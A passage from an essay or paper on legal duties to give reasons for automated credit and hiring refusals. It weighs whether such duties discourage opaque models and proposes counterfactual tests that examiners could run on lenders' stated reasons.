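One argument for these duties is that they make opaque models less attractive. A lender that has to give the real reasons for every refusal has less work to do if its model makes them easy to find. With an additive model, the lender can calculate the reasons by subtraction, as above, and show an examiner exactly how it did so, whereas with a large network it has to choose an explanation method, defend the choice and check the results.

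There are only weak signs of such an effect. The banks in the ECB workshops avoided generative AI for credit scoring partly because they doubted its trustworthiness, but they relied mainly on tree-based models, which can also be too large for a person to read. The law allows this, since neither Regulation B nor the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment requires an interpretable model, and a company can add explanation software to almost any model it already has.

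The opposing view is that evaluators will produce plausible-looking reasons that nobody checks. A lender could run SHAP once and print the first four inputs. The applicant would not know that a second run might have produced a different list, as often happened in the tests by Hwang and colleagues. CK's case is stronger evidence for this view, because the enforcing authority accepted an explanation that was visibly inconsistent with the refusal, even though a court had ruled in her favor.

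The second view currently seems closer to the truth, at least when only the person being evaluated reads the explanation. The duties are still useful, because a written reason can later be proved false, whereas the Workday plaintiffs are still arguing about whether the software scored them. The duty to give reasons also requires the evaluator to keep some record of how it reached its decision.

Regulators could check many of these claims without reading the model's parameters. For a sample of refusal letters, an examiner could change the first input listed in each letter to a typical value for the comparison group and run the model again. If the refused loan applicant's credit use falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the score drops from 0.65 to −1.45 and the lender approves the loan, which supports the stated reason. If the score barely changed, the lender would have to explain why it listed that input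 first. There might be a good reason, such as another input recording nearly the same fact, but a lender whose letters often failed this test would probably be giving unreliable reasons.

EU data protection authorities can already demand the information they need for such a test. The Court of Justice also requires companies to show the authorities material that the companies claim is secret. To test a language model that scores CVs, the examiner would need many matched CVs instead of one changed input.
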